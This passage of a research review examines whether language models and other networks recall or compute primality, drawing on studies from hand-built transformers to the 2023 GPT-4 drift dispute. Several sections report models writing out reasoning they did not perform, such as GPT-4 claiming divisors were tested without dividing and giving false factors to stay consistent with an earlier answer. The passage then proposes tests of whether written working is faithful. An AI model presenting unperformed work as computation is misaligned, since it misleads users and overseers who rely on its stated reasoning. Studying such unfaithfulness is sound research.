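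The more practical objection is that these classes describe behavior as inputs grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the claim holds only for primes above a certain size, but they tested primes between 1,000 and 20,000. For any fixed range, a large enough network could store the complete list of primes. It could also do trial division in parallel, because none of the 34 divisions needed to test 19,997 depends on the result of another.

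Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, describe a small transformer that does this. An AI agent wrote its weights directly in code, without any training. The network finds the smallest prime factor of any number below 100,000, and if there is no smaller factor, it returns the number itself, which is then prime. It works as follows:

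1. An attention layer weights each digit by its place value and adds the results, which turns the five digits into a single quantity, $n$.
2. The next layer has one neuron for each of the 65 primes up to 316, the square root of 100,000. The neuron for prime $p$ receives $n/p$ and is active only if this is a whole number.
3. Active neurons suppress those for larger primes, so only the smallest factor remains.
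4. A second block outputs the digits of that factor, or copies the original number if no neuron was active.

Step 2 uses a cosine wave that peaks at every whole number:

$$\text{activity}=\max\left(0,\;1+10^4\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{p}-1\right)\right)$$

If $p$ divides $n$, the cosine is 1 and so is the activity. Otherwise $n/p$ is at least 1/313 away from a whole number, so the expression in brackets is negative and the activity is zero.

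The network got all 2,000 new test numbers right. It does every division at once, so it can determine whether a five-digit number is prime in a single pass. But it was built for this one task, with an unusual activation function and 64-bit precision, and we can't tell from its success whether a language model would learn the same method from text.

Some of the parts needed for parallel trial division appear in trained networks. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to continue sequences of pseudo-random numbers. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, grouped numbers by their remainders on division by different primes. This is close to what parallel trial division needs, although the task was not primality testing.

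Parallel trial division becomes impractical for long numbers. It needs 65 primes as divisors to cover all five-digit numbers, 9,592 for ten-digit numbers, and about 455 million for twenty-digit numbers. The claim that one pass is not enough is therefore much more plausible for a twenty-digit number than for 19,997, though it remains unproved.

### What networks learn from classifying integers

Researchers have also trained networks specifically to classify integers. With one partial exception, these networks learned only from labelled numbers or number sequences, not ordinary text, so they are not language models. Their results show what networks can learn under favourable conditions, but not how a chat model answers.

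Success depends heavily on how the researchers write the numbers. In *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several networks to give the remainder when a number of up to ten digits is divided by a small prime. A simple network that received the number as a single value told odd from even with about 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 86.4% with separate decimal digits and 100% with binary digits, because the last binary digit shows whether the number is odd or even.

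Division by 3 is harder because it depends on every digit. BERT, a 2018 Google model pretrained on text, scored about 33% from the digits alone, which is no better than guessing among three remainders. It scored 100% when the researchers added the sum of the digits to the input, which did the difficult part of the calculation in advance. A linear regression also got every test number right after only 150 examples, but it was given waves that repeat every three numbers, which already encode the remainder.

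*Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) found a similar effect in a calculation on Collatz sequences, in which each number determines the next by a fixed rule. Transformers had to predict the lengths of two loops in the calculation, which depend on the last binary digits of the input. When the researchers wrote the numbers in an odd base, where those digits are hard to recover, the models always gave the most common answer and were right 25% of the time. Training can evidently settle on a constant guess when it finds no better method.

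Attempts to classify primes directly have not produced anything like trial division. *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) used XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on numbers written as 24 binary digits. Its published results imply that the classifier labeled about 35% of primes and 32% of composites as prime, a balanced accuracy of only about 51%. The paper attributes such failures to the randomness of the primes. But labeling every odd number as prime would have scored about 77% using only the last binary digit. Because the classifier missed this rule, its failure is poor evidence about what can be learned.

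The network in *Exploring Prime Number Classification* (Lee and Kim, 2024) appears to have done much better. It trained on numbers up to 1 million and correctly classified 99.9% of primes and 79.0% of non-primes between 1 million and 3 million. Lee and Kim suggest that it may have recognized deeper mathematical properties. They doubt that it works like a sieve, which eliminates the multiples of each prime, because it did about as well when trained without the numbers below 10,000.

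A simpler explanation is a surface rule that labels any number divisible by 2, 3 or 5 as non-prime. The encoding placed each number in a grid with 150 positions along each side, and one of the three coordinates was the number's remainder when divided by 150. Since 150 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 5, that coordinate alone shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number. About 6.9% of integers around 2 million are prime and 73.3% are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so the rule would get 73.3 / 93.1 = 78.8% of non-primes right, almost exactly the network's score. The rule would work equally well without training on small numbers.

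Lee and Kim later tested the network on numbers between 4 and 6 million. It classified 78% of non-primes correctly, and 24% of the numbers it called prime were prime. The rule would give the same two figures. It also explains why many of the errors were products of exactly two primes. The network classified 71% of such products as prime. The published error rates for different numbers of factors don't fit the rule perfectly, so the network may have learned a slightly different one.

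*Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) traced a network's success to a surface rule more directly. Lowry-Duda trained small transformers to predict whether a number is squarefree, meaning not divisible by any square larger than 1. About 60.8% of numbers are squarefree. The models received each number's remainders on division by the first 100 primes, which made it hard to detect a square such as 4 directly, and they reached 70.6% accuracy.

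A model that received only a number's remainders for 2 and 3 predicted whether the number was squarefree with 70.1% accuracy. Lowry-Duda showed that knowing only whether the number is even works about as well. About 81% of odd numbers are squarefree, but only 41% of even numbers are, so answering "yes" for odd numbers and "no" for even ones is right 70.3% of the time. The models had learned that a number with a small prime factor is more likely to have a square factor too. According to Lowry-Duda, mathematicians kept looking for a way the models might be computing the answer, when the models were predicting it.

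The same models failed to learn to tell whether a squarefree number, one with no repeated prime factor, has an odd or even number of prime factors. The Möbius function is −1 in the odd case, +1 in the even case, and 0 for numbers that aren't squarefree. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proves that some simpler networks can't learn this function in any reasonable amount of training once the numbers are long enough. An ordinary transformer can fall outside the proof's assumptions, although Pozdnyakov expects it to fail too. The proof also leaves open whether networks can learn primality, because the function is −1 for every prime and for some composites, such as 30 (2 × 3 × 5).

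*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) gives a more encouraging theoretical result, that a network could learn to classify primes up to $N$ accurately from a number of examples well above $(\ln N)^2$, which is only about 133 for $N$ = 100,000. This works because a short program can test for primality. But the result applies to the network with the shortest description among those that fit the examples, and ordinary training does not search for that network.

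Even when a network does well on the kind of numbers it trained on, it may fail on larger ones. Kakkar (2026), in *Neural Prime Sieves*, trained a network to recognize special families of primes between 10 million and 1 billion. Every input was already a known prime, and the network received its remainders on division by small primes along with the gap to the previous prime. One family is the safe primes, for which $(p-1)/2$ is also prime. The table gives the share of each family's members that the network found in its main run. (Machine-learning papers call this share "recall", but it has nothing to do with memory.)

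| Size of the primes | Safe primes (%) | Twin primes (%) | Isolated primes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 99.7 | 94.3 | 80.9 |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 98.6 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 90.4 | 76.4 | 88.7 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 47.1 | 63.9 | 94.4 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 7.7 | 52.7 | 98.4 |

The final figure for safe primes ranged from 20.1% to 42.9% in three repeat runs with different random starting points. The average was 31.1%, still a large fall from 99.7%.

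Kakkar links the fall to the growing rarity of safe primes. But the network could have used its inputs to check whether a small prime divides $(p-1)/2$. That check never rejects a true safe prime, however large or rare, so a network that had learned it in a general form would have kept finding nearly all safe primes. This network seems to have learned a version that worked only for primes of roughly the size it trained on.

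Kakkar regards the rise for isolated primes as evidence of real arithmetic learning. A prime p is isolated if neither p − 2 nor p + 2 is prime, and otherwise it is a twin. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the network answers "isolated" more often as numbers grow. It would then find more of the isolated primes and fewer of the twins, as both columns show.

Other patterns hold up better at large sizes. In *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on the factorizations of the first 100 billion integers, written as a sequence of tree diagrams. The model predicted the next element with about 40% accuracy, and its performance stayed stable between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup>. Its task was easier in one respect, because it was given the factorizations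 of the preceding numbers. Multiples of small primes recur at fixed intervals, so some of the pattern presumably continues however large the numbers become.

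## What have tests of language models on prime numbers found?

In the best-known tests, from 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often failed to recognize primes that appear in widely published lists. Zhang and colleagues asked both models about 500 primes, picked at random between 1,000 and 20,000, with questions such as "Is 9677 a prime number?" They used only primes because they wanted to study how models justify wrong answers, and a model that wrongly calls a prime composite usually offers factors, which are easy to check.

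### A test made only of primes

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when asked directly | 32.2% | 25.2% |
| False factorizations rejected in a separate session | 36.9% (125 of 339) | 92.5% (346 of 374) |
| Correct when asked to think step by step | 99.6% | 92.6% |

When asked directly, both models almost always began with "yes" or "no" and explained afterwards, so they answered in a single pass. Both did worse than a coin toss. Making the sampling more random changed little, with ChatGPT getting between 310 and 339 of the 500 questions wrong and GPT-4 between 365 and 377.

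Every number in the test is among the first 2,262 primes, so any list of the first 10,000 primes includes them all. About 40% of the primes in the test's range are among the first 1,000. A model that had stored only those 1,000 and answered "no" to every other number would have scored about 40%, better than either model did.

The false factorizations often multiplied out to a number close to the original. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 is 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685, and that 10,733 is 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. In both cases, the last digit alone shows that the product is wrong.

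Zhang and colleagues then took the factors from each wrong answer and asked the same model about them in a new session, for example whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorizations. (The paper's abstract gives 87% for GPT-4 and 67% for ChatGPT, but those are averages over three tasks, two of which don't involve primes.) The researchers conclude that GPT-4 often "knew" its factors were wrong and gave them only to stay consistent with the "no" it had already written.

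GPT-4's high rejection rate is weaker evidence of division than it seems. The numbers were all prime, so the correct answer to the follow-up questions was always "no". GPT-4 had also answered "no" to three quarters of the original questions, and a general tendency to say "no" would produce both results. Questions about true divisors, such as whether 9,685 is divisible by 13, would have shown whether GPT-4 could distinguish divisors from non-divisors. ChatGPT's result is easier to interpret. It failed to reject most of its false factorizations, so it wasn't reliably doing even a single division.

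The step-by-step results have a similar problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut ChatGPT's errors from 339 to 2 and GPT-4's from 374 to 37. The models may have begun to test divisors, or they may have switched from usually answering "no" to usually answering "yes". The results fit both explanations because the test included no composites.

### Did GPT-4 get worse at recognizing primes?

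The lack of composites caused a public dispute a few months later. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 500 primes, asking the models to think step by step. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse, and the result seemed to confirm it.

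Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They gave the same models 500 composites from the same range, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime, as it had done with the actual primes. The June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from mostly answering "composite" to mostly answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and only their usual answer had changed.

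Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, drawn at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. The later version of their paper gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answer only yes or no | 59.6 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 60.4 |

GPT-4's new figures differ from the original ones because the new test also includes composites. In June, GPT-4 labeled 488 of the 500 primes composite, so it still got only 2.4% of them right. It also labeled 499 of the 500 composites correctly, which brought its overall accuracy to 51.1%. If its March accuracy on primes was still 97.6%, it must have got about 70% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall.

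### Why one model scored 84% and also failed

The two teams used different composites, which reconciles GPT-4's 84.0% accuracy on Chen and colleagues' test with Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A model that calls a number prime unless its last digit rules that out would get all the primes and 67% of these composites right, for an accuracy of 83.7% on that test.

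The same rule would misclassify all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites as prime, because none of them is even or ends in 5. The March version of GPT-4 labeled nearly all of them prime, so a last-digit check accounts for both results.

The examples Chen and colleagues published suggest the same thing. In March, GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450, which is even, and 9,175, which ends in 5. With 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323. The researchers read its working for eight randomly chosen numbers and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But a last-digit rule would also be right about most numbers in their test, so this is not strong evidence that GPT-4 used trial division.

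This could also explain why the step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4's March version from 59.6% to 84.0%. In its written steps for 16,450, the model first checked whether the number was even. Writing out the steps may have helped mainly by making the model check the last digit before it answered.

### Listing divisors without dividing

Narayanan and Kapoor also read the steps the models wrote out. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version of GPT-4 correctly listed all the odd primes it needed to test, from 3 to 139. It then stated, without showing any division, that none of them divides 19,997, and correctly concluded that the number is prime. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in most cases the models wrote as if they had carried out the test when they had not.

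Chen and colleagues present the same response as an example of correct reasoning. They add that when they asked again, GPT-4 explicitly checked 19,997 against each prime. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is unclear exactly what counts as reasoning. They would count a written remainder for every prime as clear evidence of it, but are unsure about a response that only states that each prime does not divide the number.

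GPT-4's results on composites are more informative than the wording of any one response. It called nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime. If it had been doing the divisions without writing them down, it should have found their factors, so whatever it did between listing the divisors and stating its conclusion was not reliable trial division.

The June version of GPT-4 usually answered only yes or no, despite the instruction to think step by step. Its average response was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. Comparing the two versions therefore also means comparing answers that include written working with answers that don't.

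Scoring affected the results for GPT-3.5. In March, it tended to write "[No]" first and then reason step by step to the correct conclusion that the number was prime. Chen and colleagues counted the first answer, so they marked these responses wrong. Zhang and colleagues had judged step-by-step responses by reading them, and they found that ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, was correct on 99.6% of the same primes. The two studies also used different prompts, but part of the gap between their results probably comes from whether the first answer or the final conclusion counted when a response contradicted itself.

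### Were the models recalling any primes?

In the 2023 results, the models either gave mostly one answer or did about as well as a last-digit rule. A model that used a complete stored list of the primes up to 20,000, or that reliably carried out trial division, would have scored 100% on both sets of composites, so neither recall nor computation can have contributed much.

The best way to test for recall is to have the model answer in a single pass, so that it cannot write out a calculation. On Chen and colleagues' test, no model version scored above 60.4% without written steps, while always giving the same answer scores 50%. A rule based on the last digit would have scored far higher than any of them.

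Some recall could still be hidden in these scores. The June version of GPT-4 classified only 13 of the 1,000 numbers as prime, and 12 of them were. About three quarters of the test numbers that pass a last-digit check are prime, so picking 13 of those at random would yield about 10 primes. The difference is too small to be much evidence that the model recognized a few primes and rejected everything else.

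We can make a similar estimate for the March version if we assume that, without written steps, it identified the same share of primes as GPT-4 did in Zhang and colleagues' test, about 25%. Its overall accuracy of 59.6% would then mean that it called about 6% of the composites prime. If it never made this mistake with a number that was even or ended in 5, it called about 18% of the remaining composites prime. Its ability to tell primes from composites that look like primes would therefore be very weak. This estimate is rough because the two studies worded their questions differently.

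These scores measure how the models answered, not what they had stored. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between capability and behaviour. Pretraining gives a model its capabilities, and developers rarely repeat it because it is expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and can change which capabilities a model displays. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one version may have been fine-tuned on more questions about primes and another on more about composites, but they have no direct evidence for this.

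If they are right, the March and June versions of GPT-4 had similar knowledge of primes, even though one accepted nearly all of the 500 and the other only 12. A low score therefore shows only that any stored list of primes had little influence on the answers, not that the model had no such list.

### Famous primes and their lookalikes

In a later test, reported in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, Rahman (2025) gave five chat systems 100 numerical problems, 25 of which asked whether a number is prime. These numbers ranged from 5 to a 54-digit number and included some that are well known for being prime. The systems were OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and Rahman ran the test three times on each.

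o1 did best on the primality questions, and the other four scored at a similar, lower level. At least 17 of the 25 numbers are prime, so a model that called everything prime would have scored at least 68%. Three of the weaker systems had scored between 53% and 64% on the preceding set of problems and did only slightly better on this one. They may have done no better than a constant guess.

Ten of the questions concerned numbers of the form 2<sup>p</sup> − 1. Five of these numbers are Mersenne primes, the famous primes of this form, such as 2<sup>13</sup> − 1 = 8,191. The other five are composite, and Rahman calls them lookalikes. The systems did well on the Mersenne primes whatever their size, but they often called lookalikes such as 2<sup>27</sup> − 1 and 2<sup>29</sup> − 1 prime.

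The number 2<sup>27</sup> − 1 is composite because it is divisible by 7. Since 2<sup>27</sup> is 8<sup>9</sup>, and 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, 8<sup>9</sup> does too, and subtracting 1 gives a multiple of 7. Rahman mentions an even quicker test: 2<sup>p</sup> − 1 can be prime only if p is prime, and 27 is not. The second lookalike, 2<sup>29</sup> − 1, is harder to rule out because 29 is prime and the number's smallest prime factor is 233.

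A system that reliably tested small divisors would have rejected 2<sup>27</sup> − 1. So would one that relied on a memorized list of the exponents that give Mersenne primes, since the list begins 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 31 and includes neither 27 nor 29. The errors better fit a surface rule that numbers written as 2<sup>p</sup> − 1 are usually prime. This rule correctly labels every Mersenne prime as prime, but it also gives that label to every composite number written the same way.

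The systems succeeded with Mersenne primes "whatever their size", but the largest one in the test, 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, has only ten digits. They made most of their other errors on large primes, and the four longest numbers in the test have between 17 and 54 digits. These four are also in published lists of special primes (two are Fibonacci numbers, for example), but they are surely less well known than the Mersenne primes. Either weaker recall of less famous numbers or computation that fails on long numbers would explain the errors.

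Each number received only 15 answers, three from each of the five systems, which is too few to settle the matter. Rahman averages the results for each number over all five systems, so it is unclear whether o1 also misjudged the lookalikes or only the weaker systems did.

Either the test date Rahman gives or one of the model names must be wrong. Rahman dates the tests to the week beginning December 30, 2024, but the table of systems lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic did not release until February 2025.

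*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025), a September 2025 version of the study, repeats the same primality results and model name. It adds newer reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, but tests them only on a number puzzle called the 24 game. For that puzzle, Rahman and Mishra told the models not to use code and had to switch off ChatGPT's coding tools to enforce this. The primality prompts did not include this instruction, so some of the systems may have run a program instead of answering by themselves.

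### Where do the false factors come from?

Memory can also produce wrong answers about primes. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, argue that models often make false statements because a few words or digits in the question are strongly associated with the wrong output. Their tests included questions such as whether 7,411 is prime and, if not, what its factors are. They chose 100 such questions for which the model often repeated the same false output.

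For each question, the researchers created hundreds of variants by replacing some of the tokens with similar ones. They searched for the combination of original tokens that most increased the probability of the false output. To check the result, they kept those tokens, which made up half the question, and replaced the other half with unrelated material, including random tokens. If the false output still appeared, it did not depend on the whole question.

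On the prime questions, the false output returned 70.4% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 29.4% with the smaller OLMo-7B-instruct. When Sun and colleagues chose the tokens by other standard methods, the rates were 18 to 39% for Llama and 19 to 25% for OLMo. The association was therefore much clearer in Llama than in OLMo, where the chosen tokens brought back the false output only slightly more often than those from the best alternative method.

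OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could look for the source of these associations. They calculated what share of the documents containing the trigger tokens also contained the false output. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how often the model repeated the false output. The approach resembles Razeghi and colleagues' counts of numbers that occur close together, except that it covers whole documents and tries to explain errors instead of correct answers.

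The correlation covers every type of question in the study, including ones about senators and scientific references, so it does not show how strong the link is for primes. The method can also leave the number's own tokens in place. If all of its digits remained, a model with a consistent but faulty way of factoring would also give the same wrong factors each time. The results support the view that some false factorizations come from fragments of training text, but they do not rule out bad arithmetic.

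### What these tests leave out

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026 on primality. The strongest model they tested on it was o1, from 2024. Current reasoning models write out long working, which should make trial division on four- and five-digit numbers much easier. GPT-4's failures in 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current models. A new test would have to switch off code and web search to show what a model can do unaided.

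The studies also don't compare accuracy on well-known and obscure primes of similar size. Zhang and colleagues published their data, and about 200 of their 500 numbers should be among the first 1,000 primes. Much higher accuracy on those than on the other 300 would suggest that the models were recalling the list of the first 1,000 primes, which is more common than longer lists, although smaller numbers are also easier to test by division.

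All of the evidence comes from the models' output or from changes to the question. None of these studies looked inside a model for a stored link between a number and the word "prime", or for the remainders that trial division would produce. Nikankin and colleagues did trace models' answers to particular neurons, but for arithmetic questions.

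## Does written-out working show that an answer was computed?

A chat assistant asked "Is 10,403 prime?" can reply at once, write out some steps first, or write and run a short program. The correct answer is no, because 10,403 is 101 × 103. How much a correct answer reveals about recall depends on which method the assistant used.

If the model runs a program that divides 10,403 by one number after another, the answer is reliable, but the program does the arithmetic. The model only has to write standard code that works for any number. The result doesn't show whether the model has the factors of 10,403 stored in its weights or could compute them without the program.

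*AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several leading models on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 digit to 100, and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually did. But a model with a calculator may still do small multiplications itself, as Sato (2026) points out in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*. A test that permits code therefore has to record whether the model ran any.

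### What written steps add

Writing out steps helps models calculate. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 23.1% of GSM8K's school-level word problems when it answered directly and 91.1% when it wrote out its steps. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, writing out steps raised its accuracy only from 74.1% to 78.7%. If the model had stored the answers to the word problems, it should have answered many more of them directly, as it did with the knowledge questions.

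A model that writes out its working may still have recalled parts of it. When it writes 20 + 80 = 100, it has to produce the 100 without writing any further steps, so each result after an equals sign could be either recalled or computed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a model's internal state at the equals sign could predict the result it was about to write, with up to about 92% accuracy. The result was mostly determined by then, but the classifiers don't show whether the model had added the numbers or remembered their sum.

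### A standard for written trial division

Trial division is a good case for setting a standard, because the steps it needs are known in advance. For each prime $p$, the working should state a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ that satisfy:

$$10{,}403=p\,q+r,\qquad 0\le r<p$$

The square root of 10,403 is just under 102, so the primes to try run from 2 to 101. There are 26 of them. The first 25 divisions leave a remainder, and the last one finds the factor:

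| Prime | Quotient | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,201 | 1 |
| 3 | 3,467 | 2 |
| 5 | 2,080 | 3 |
| 7 | 1,486 | 1 |
| 11 | 945 | 8 |
| 13 | 800 | 3 |
| 17 to 89 (18 primes) | … | never 0 |
| 97 | 107 | 24 |
| 101 | 103 | 0 |

Anyone can check a line by multiplying and adding, for example 97 × 107 + 24 = 10,403. The remainders are also hard to get without dividing, because hardly any text mentions that 10,403 leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 97, and random guesses would get all 25 non-zero remainders right only about once in 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> attempts.

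Correct remainders show that the model did the divisions, but its conclusion may still have come from memory. A model that has stored 10,403 = 101 × 103 could write out all 26 lines and then give the answer it would have given anyway. The standard must therefore also require that changing a step changes the conclusion.

To test this, a researcher could change the remainder of 10,403 ÷ 7 from 1 to 0 in the working and let the model continue from there. If the conclusion depends on the steps, the model should stop and give 7 as a factor. It might instead correct the line, because 7 × 1,486 is only 10,402, and that would also show that it was using the working. But if it leaves the line uncorrected and still arrives at 101 × 103, the change had no effect on its answer. The result is easier to interpret with a prime such as 10,463, where a false zero should change the answer from "prime" to "composite".

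To show whether a model uses its written working, a test has to change an early step. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied three small models, with 1 to 3 billion weights, on GSM8K problems. When Liu replaced the last number in their working with a wrong one, accuracy fell almost to zero, although the earlier steps were still correct. Shuffling the steps did little harm. The models were mostly copying whatever number came last. Changing only the final line may therefore change a model's answer even if the model makes no use of the reasoning. Liu found that models with 7 to 8 billion weights began to copy more selectively.

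A bare list of divisors followed by a verdict, like the ones GPT-4 wrote in 2023, doesn't meet the standard. Neither does the format in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), which asks models to factor a number and mark each attempted prime as true or false. The correct record for 10,403 starts with 25 falses and a true for 101, then factors the remaining 103. A model could fill this in without dividing if it remembered the factors. It could also mark every attempt false for 10,463 if it remembered that the number is prime.

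In an example from Sun and colleagues, an open model was asked whether 10,463 is prime. It answered no and gave the factorization 103 × 101, which actually equals 10,403. A written remainder would have exposed the error, because dividing 10,463 by 101 leaves 60. When the researchers changed the number in the prompt to 12,310,463, the model again wrongly gave 103 as a factor. It seems to have associated 103 with some of the digits, and its factorization looks like working but isn't the result of any correct calculation.

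### Reasoning at length in o1

The standard cannot be applied when a developer hides the working. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, but showed users only the final answer and the number of reasoning tokens. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* therefore used accuracy and token counts to test whether the September 2024 preview version of o1 was still sensitive to how probable a text is.

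In one task, o1 decoded messages written in a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same for every message, so a model that followed them reliably would do equally well on all of them. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the decoded text was improbable to 92% when it was probable, and it tended to use more tokens on the improbable messages. Long reasoning had therefore not made its answers independent of what is common in text. This doesn't show that o1 had memorized the probable messages, since a preference for likely wording would have the same effect.

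There is much less evidence on numbers. The study's only number task was to apply a linear function, in a common version and a rare one. GPT-4 had shown a large gap between the two versions a year earlier, but o1 scored about the same on both and used almost the same number of tokens.

That result is encouraging, but the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. o1 also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of word sorting and the cipher at first, but when the researchers made those tasks harder, it did better on the common versions. They did not try a harder version of the linear function. They also left out tasks with many examples because o1 was expensive to run, and they report no results for counting, where GPT-4 had favoured common numbers.

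### Tracing memorization one token at a time

When a model's working and training text are both public, researchers can look for signs of memorization within the steps. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, did this for the 13-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. Their method, called STIM, takes one token of the working at a time and looks at the 20 tokens the model considered most likely at that point. It then compares the model's probabilities with counts from the corpus:

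$$\text{score}=\rho\big(P(x_i),\,f(w,x_i)\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,20$$

Here $P(x_i)$ is the probability of candidate $x_i$, and $f(w,x_i)$ is how often $x_i$ occurs in the corpus with $w$, some part of the context. $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the candidates by the model's probabilities gives the same order as ranking them by count, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

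Each token gets three scores. For the local score, $w$ is the run of words just before the token. For the second score, $w$ is the five most influential tokens in the question, and for the third, it is the five most influential tokens in the part of the answer already written.

Li and colleagues used GSM8K word problems and the bare formulas from their solutions. They also made less familiar versions with larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers. In a sample of wrong answers, they used one model to find the first faulty step and another, GPT-4o, to mark the wrong tokens in it. The last three columns give the share of wrong tokens for which each score was highest. All figures are percentages.

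| Task | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy without steps | Local | Earlier working | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 82.0 | not reported | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
| Word problems, unfamiliar | 25.6 | not reported | 47.4 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| Formulas | 89.8 | 33.3 | 51.7 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Formulas, unfamiliar | 39.3 | 11.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 30.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that local memorization causes up to 67% of wrong tokens, which goes a little further than their figures support. One of the three scores is always the highest, even if all of them are low, so the shares add up to 100% whether or not memorization caused the errors.

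The scores help to locate mistakes, which is better evidence that they are meaningful. In faulty steps of word problems, the token with the highest score was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. For formulas, the figures were 41.0% and 20.9%. Common phrases in the training text seem to contribute to some of the model's errors.

The method is less informative about correct steps. After "10 + 15 =", the number 25 is probably both the model's top prediction and the most frequent continuation in the corpus, whether the model computes the sum or recalls it. In the original problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. In the unfamiliar versions, incorrect steps had higher scores, which Li and colleagues interpret as the model using memorized patterns that don't fit. But the unfamiliar problems are also harder to calculate, so the fall in accuracy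 from 82.0% to 25.6% does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity alone.

### Arithmetic in a single pass

Forbidding written steps avoids the question of whether they are genuine and tests only what the model can do internally. Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, built a benchmark in which the model doesn't write even the result. A typical item tells the model to respond to an unrelated task in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English otherwise, so it has to make the comparison before writing its first word. The benchmark has 4,000 items, an eighth of them arithmetic. GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models tested, with about 75% correct.

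English was never the correct choice in these items, so a model that always switched language would have scored 100%. Hagendorff and Fabi checked for this with 800 reversed items, on which the models averaged 86.5%. The models therefore probably weren't always switching, though Hagendorff and Fabi say they can't rule out other shortcuts.

Hagendorff and Fabi's test with larger sums has a more serious problem. The model must judge whether a sum equals a stated result, and the stated result is always wrong by about 20%. A model can therefore answer correctly by making a rough estimate or by always answering "no". GPT-4o mini scored 85.8% on this test but only 39.9% on the main benchmark, and Hagendorff and Fabi suspect a shortcut.

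A model is much less likely to be right by luck when it has to give the number itself. Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer and tested every multiplication in order of size. The model got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. Although a table of that size is small enough to memorize, Sato argues that memorized facts would leave random gaps, so a long run without errors suggests that the model used a procedure. This argument is persuasive unless the training data covered the whole table, as synthetic mathematics data might.

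Sato also compared seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99, using counts from C4, a public collection of web text. The correlation between how often a multiplication occurs in C4 and whether the model gets it right fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. Sato interprets this as a shift from memorization to rules. However, C4 is only a stand-in for Qwen's training text, which is not public, and part of the fall is due to the largest model's high accuracy. That model got 98.6% right, and with so few errors the correlation could hardly exceed 0.21, compared with 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 55.0% right. As a share of these limits, which ignore ties in the counts, the correlation still fell, from about 31% to 18%.

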